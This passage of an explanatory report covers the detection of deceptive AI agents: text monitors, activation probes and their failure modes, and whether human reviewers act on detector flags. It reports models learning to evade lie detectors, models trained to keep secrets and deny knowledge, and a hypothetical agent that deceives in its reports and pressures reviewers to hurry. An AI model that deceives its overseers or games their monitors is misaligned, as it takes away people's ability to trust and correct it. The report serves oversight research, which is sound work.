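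The choice of theory mainly changed how readily the models judged statements true. They judged 88% of statements true when they used Levine's truth-default theory, but only 32% when they used the verifiability approach, which expects honest people to offer details that someone could check. Average accuracy ranged only from 51% to 59% across the seven theories. Levine, whose theory was among those tested, did not help build the system or analyse its results.

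The models made errors very similar to human ones. They judged 58.3% of statements true and were right 54.6% of the time. If half the statements were lies, the models recognised about 63% of truths and 46% of lies, almost the same as the 61% and 47% for people in Bond and DePaulo's data. A reviewer who asks a chatbot for a second opinion on a report's wording may get one with the same weakness as her own. Stronger models may do better, and so may models that are first shown examples of known lies.

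A text detector has more evidence if it can also read a model's written reasoning, where the model may state a plan to mislead. But this evidence may be getting scarcer. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This is one reason Anthropic wants better ways to look inside its models.

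### Detectors that read internal activity

A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, which it recalculates in a series of layers. The simplest detector of this kind is a linear probe, a formula that combines the numbers from one layer into a single score. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, describe how researchers at the AI safety organisation FAR.AI trained such probes:

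1. Collect questions that each have a truthful answer and a deceptive one.
2. Run the model on each question and answer, and record the numbers in its middle layer at the end of the answer.
3. Find a weight for each number, so that the weighted total tends to be high for deceptive answers and low for truthful ones.
4. Choose a threshold that catches the desired share of deceptive answers, such as 99%.

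The questions came from a dataset that Cundy and Gleave (2025) created in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. In one question, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer admits the incident and the deceptive one denies it.

The probe turns the weighted total into a score between 0 and 1:

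score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b))

Each x is one of the model's numbers, each w is its weight, and b is a constant. A real probe uses thousands of numbers, but suppose there were only two, 2 and −1, with weights of 1.5 and 0.5 and a constant of −1. The total would be 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and the score would be 0.82. Nothing in the formula defines lying, so the probe learns whatever pattern separated the two sets of answers.

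### Sending suspect answers to trusted reviewers

Hollinsworth and colleagues used their probes while training models on the preferences of simulated reviewers. Answers the probes flagged went to a trusted but expensive reviewer, and the rest went to a cheaper one that was easier to fool. The cheaper reviewer preferred an unflagged lie to the truth about 73% of the time.

The method worked better on larger models. With the probe's threshold at 99%, undetected deception fell from 34% in a model with 1 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) to 14% in one with 405 billion. Honest and deceptive answers differed more clearly inside the larger models, which made the probes more accurate. This improvement outweighed any gain in the larger models' ability to exploit the cheap reviewer's mistakes.

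Even the 14% is high for a probe that should miss only one lie in 100. If it had still caught 99% of the trained models' lies, undetected lies would have made up at most 1% of their answers, even if the models always lied. The probe must therefore have missed a much larger share of their lies. Training may have rewarded lies that the probe missed, or the models' own answers may have differed from the ready-made ones the researchers used to train the probe.

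Training with a detector can also teach models to evade it. Cundy and Gleave found that this happened in some conditions, with models giving deceptive answers more than 85% of the time. Models learned to be honest if the detector caught enough lies or if training kept them close enough to their original behaviour.

### When probes fail

FAR.AI's method depends on training the probe with the right examples. Hollinsworth and colleagues also trained probes on two other datasets, one of simple facts and one of situations with pressure to deceive, and tested them on the original task. The table shows the results for two families of openly available models, with each probe set to catch 90% of deceptive answers. The last column applies these rates to 1,000 answers, 10 of them deceptive.

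| Model and probe | Honest answers flagged | False flags among 990 honest answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, matching dataset | 0.3% | 3 |
| Llama, other datasets | 3.7% to 14% | 37 to 139 |
| Qwen, matching dataset | 1.9% | 19 |
| Qwen, other datasets | 43% to 67% | 426 to 663 |

Training a probe on the right subject matter was not enough either. A probe trained on text by other AI systems and then used on a small Llama model's own answers flagged more than half of the truthful ones when set to catch a high share of the lies. A company would therefore need examples of its own agent deceiving people in the kind of work it does, and it may have very few.

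The task was also easy in that every lie contradicted information in the conversation. Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that a monitor reading the text would therefore spot these lies better than a probe. They have not yet tested the harder case, where the text contains no sign of the lie.

*Did you lie?*, by Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute, suggests probes may struggle with lies a model has learned to tell. On lies that models told because of their instructions, four kinds of detector all improved as models became more capable. The researchers then trained 13 models to keep secrets. One believed its user was a woman and used feminine forms when translating her words into French, but denied knowing her gender when she asked.

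The three detectors that did not read the models' reasoning had median accuracies of 81% to 85% on lies the models were told to tell, but 50% to 65% on lies they were trained to tell, where 50% is no better than guessing. A language model that read the reasoning scored 82%, but it had an advantage because Cooney and colleagues had confirmed the models' secret beliefs by finding them in the reasoning. An earlier probe had seemed to catch at least 96% of deceptive answers while flagging 1% of honest ones, but the figure fell to 73% when they corrected a calibration error.

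Probes can also respond to something other than honesty. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues put eight earlier probes through three tests that separated truth from patterns that often accompany it, and each probe failed at least one. In the hardest test, a model was told to put its answer to a sum in square brackets. The right answer appeared in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets. Nearly every probe tended to rate the wrong but obedient answer as more truthful. A probe trained on Cundy and Gleave's dataset did so in about 97% of comparisons in a large Llama model, so its score apparently depended more on obedience than on truth.

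Role-play caused similar problems. When models played characters such as a flat-earther, most probes could separate the characters' false claims from the models' ordinary answers, but the role-play instructions alone were enough to tell the two apart. When true and false answers followed the same role-play instructions, several probes did worse than chance.

von Klinski and colleagues then trained a probe on examples that included instructions to give false answers. It passed all three tests and did best on role-play, but they had designed its training with those tests in mind. They expect that other misleading patterns remain.

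A probe trained to detect deception might respond to emotional tone instead. If the deceptive examples in its training data were more anxious than the honest ones, it might flag worried but honest reports and miss calm, deceptive ones. Researchers could check for this by testing the probe on honest statements that sound distressed and lies that sound calm.

More elaborate tools may eventually do better. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for turning a model's internal activity into readable explanations. Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on tools that translate internal activity into text, but Lindsey says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

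### Whether people act on a detector's verdict

Even an accurate detector helps little if reviewers ignore it. *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2025) studied this with clips from *Golden Balls*, a British game show in which two contestants each choose to split or steal a prize averaging more than £13,000. Contestants almost always promised to split the money, but 46% chose to steal. People predicted the choice correctly 53.5% of the time, and an algorithm did so 65.6% of the time. The algorithm used facial expressions and the positivity of contestants' words, among other information, so emotion could directly affect its predictions.

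In a second experiment, 597 people each watched 20 clips. Some saw flags, either before or after watching, on four clips where the algorithm strongly predicted one choice. The table shows how often participants were right.

| Clips | No flags | Flag before watching | Flag after watching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as likely to steal | 40.7% | 60.9% | 46.9% |
| Flagged as likely to split | 62.7% | 66.6% | 62.6% |
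| Not flagged | 55.0% | 58.1% | 55.6% |
| All | 54.4% | 59.2% | 55.4% |

The rise from 54.4% to 59.2% is larger than the real benefit of early flags. About half of it came from clips without flags, where Serra-Garcia and Gneezy think the early-flag group probably did better by chance. On flagged clips, accuracy was about 64% with early flags and 55% with late ones. Participants would have scored 75% by following every flag, but nobody had told them how accurate the flags were.

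People seemed to stick with whatever they had seen first. When they explained their decisions, 71% of those who saw early flags said they had relied on the algorithm at least partly, compared with 35% of those who saw late ones. The advice that reviewers form their own view before seeing an AI's answer is meant to make them less dependent on the system they are checking. It need not apply to a good detector, whose warnings deserve more weight. A sensible order would be to show the reviewer the detector's flag, then the log, and finally the agent's report.

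People may also resist a warning because it accuses someone of lying. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) asked 373 people to judge accounts of events such as operations and car accidents. Each account came with an AI verdict ranging from a confident "lie" to a confident "truth". The researchers made up the verdicts, which were right 89% of the time for one group and 54% for the other, and told each group how accurate its AI was.

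Participants answered on the same 100-point scale. They moved an average of 19 points towards "truth" when the AI's verdict was "lie", but only 5 points towards "lie" when its verdict was "truth". They moved further away from a "lie" verdict when the AI was more confident in it.

Part of this pattern is arithmetic, because a verdict near either end of the scale leaves more room for disagreement. But the size of people's disagreement with "truth" verdicts did not clearly grow with the AI's confidence, so the reluctance to accept accusations seems real.

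It also lowered people's accuracy. Given a random true account and a random false one, the more accurate AI would rate the true one as more honest about 90% of the time, while people who had seen its verdicts would do so only 76% of the time. Loconte and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Kleinberg and Verschuere, in which a classifier was right 69% of the time by itself, but accuracy fell to chance when people could adjust or overrule it.

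Loconte and colleagues suggest that people overestimate their own ability to detect lies, presume honesty and want to avoid the social consequences of calling someone a liar. Those consequences should matter less to an overseer accusing an AI agent, but she could still be overconfident, particularly if the agent has been reliable for months.

### When the AI system is urging the reviewer to hurry

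None of these experiments combined a detector's warning with pressure to decide quickly. If hurried people favour whatever they see first, as Swaroop and colleagues' results suggest, an early warning could have even more influence under pressure, and a late one could have less because the reviewer would have to reopen a decision she had nearly made. The agent's deadline would also give her a reason to explain the warning away, as people already tend to do with accusations.

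A company could reduce this risk by holding each flagged request until someone has checked the agent's log. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 reports, 10 of them deceptive, and the detector works as well as the best-matched Llama probe. It would hold nine deceptive reports and about three honest ones, few enough to check. If a hurried reviewer could instead dismiss flags, and dismissed half of them, four or five of the nine deceptive reports would get through.

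The same rule would not work with a poorly matched detector that held hundreds of honest reports, because a reviewer could not check them all and the backlog would delay responses to real emergencies. The company should therefore measure how often the detector flags its own agent's honest reports before making the checks compulsory.

A hurried reviewer may also take the absence of a flag as a reason to skip the log, much as some of Li and colleagues' participants took visible warnings as a sign that the system was protecting them. About one unflagged report in 1,000 would be deceptive with the well-matched detector, but the figure would still be about one in 100 with a detector that did no better than guessing, as happened with some trained-in lies. To find out which figure is closer, the company can have people check a random sample of unflagged reports against the logs.
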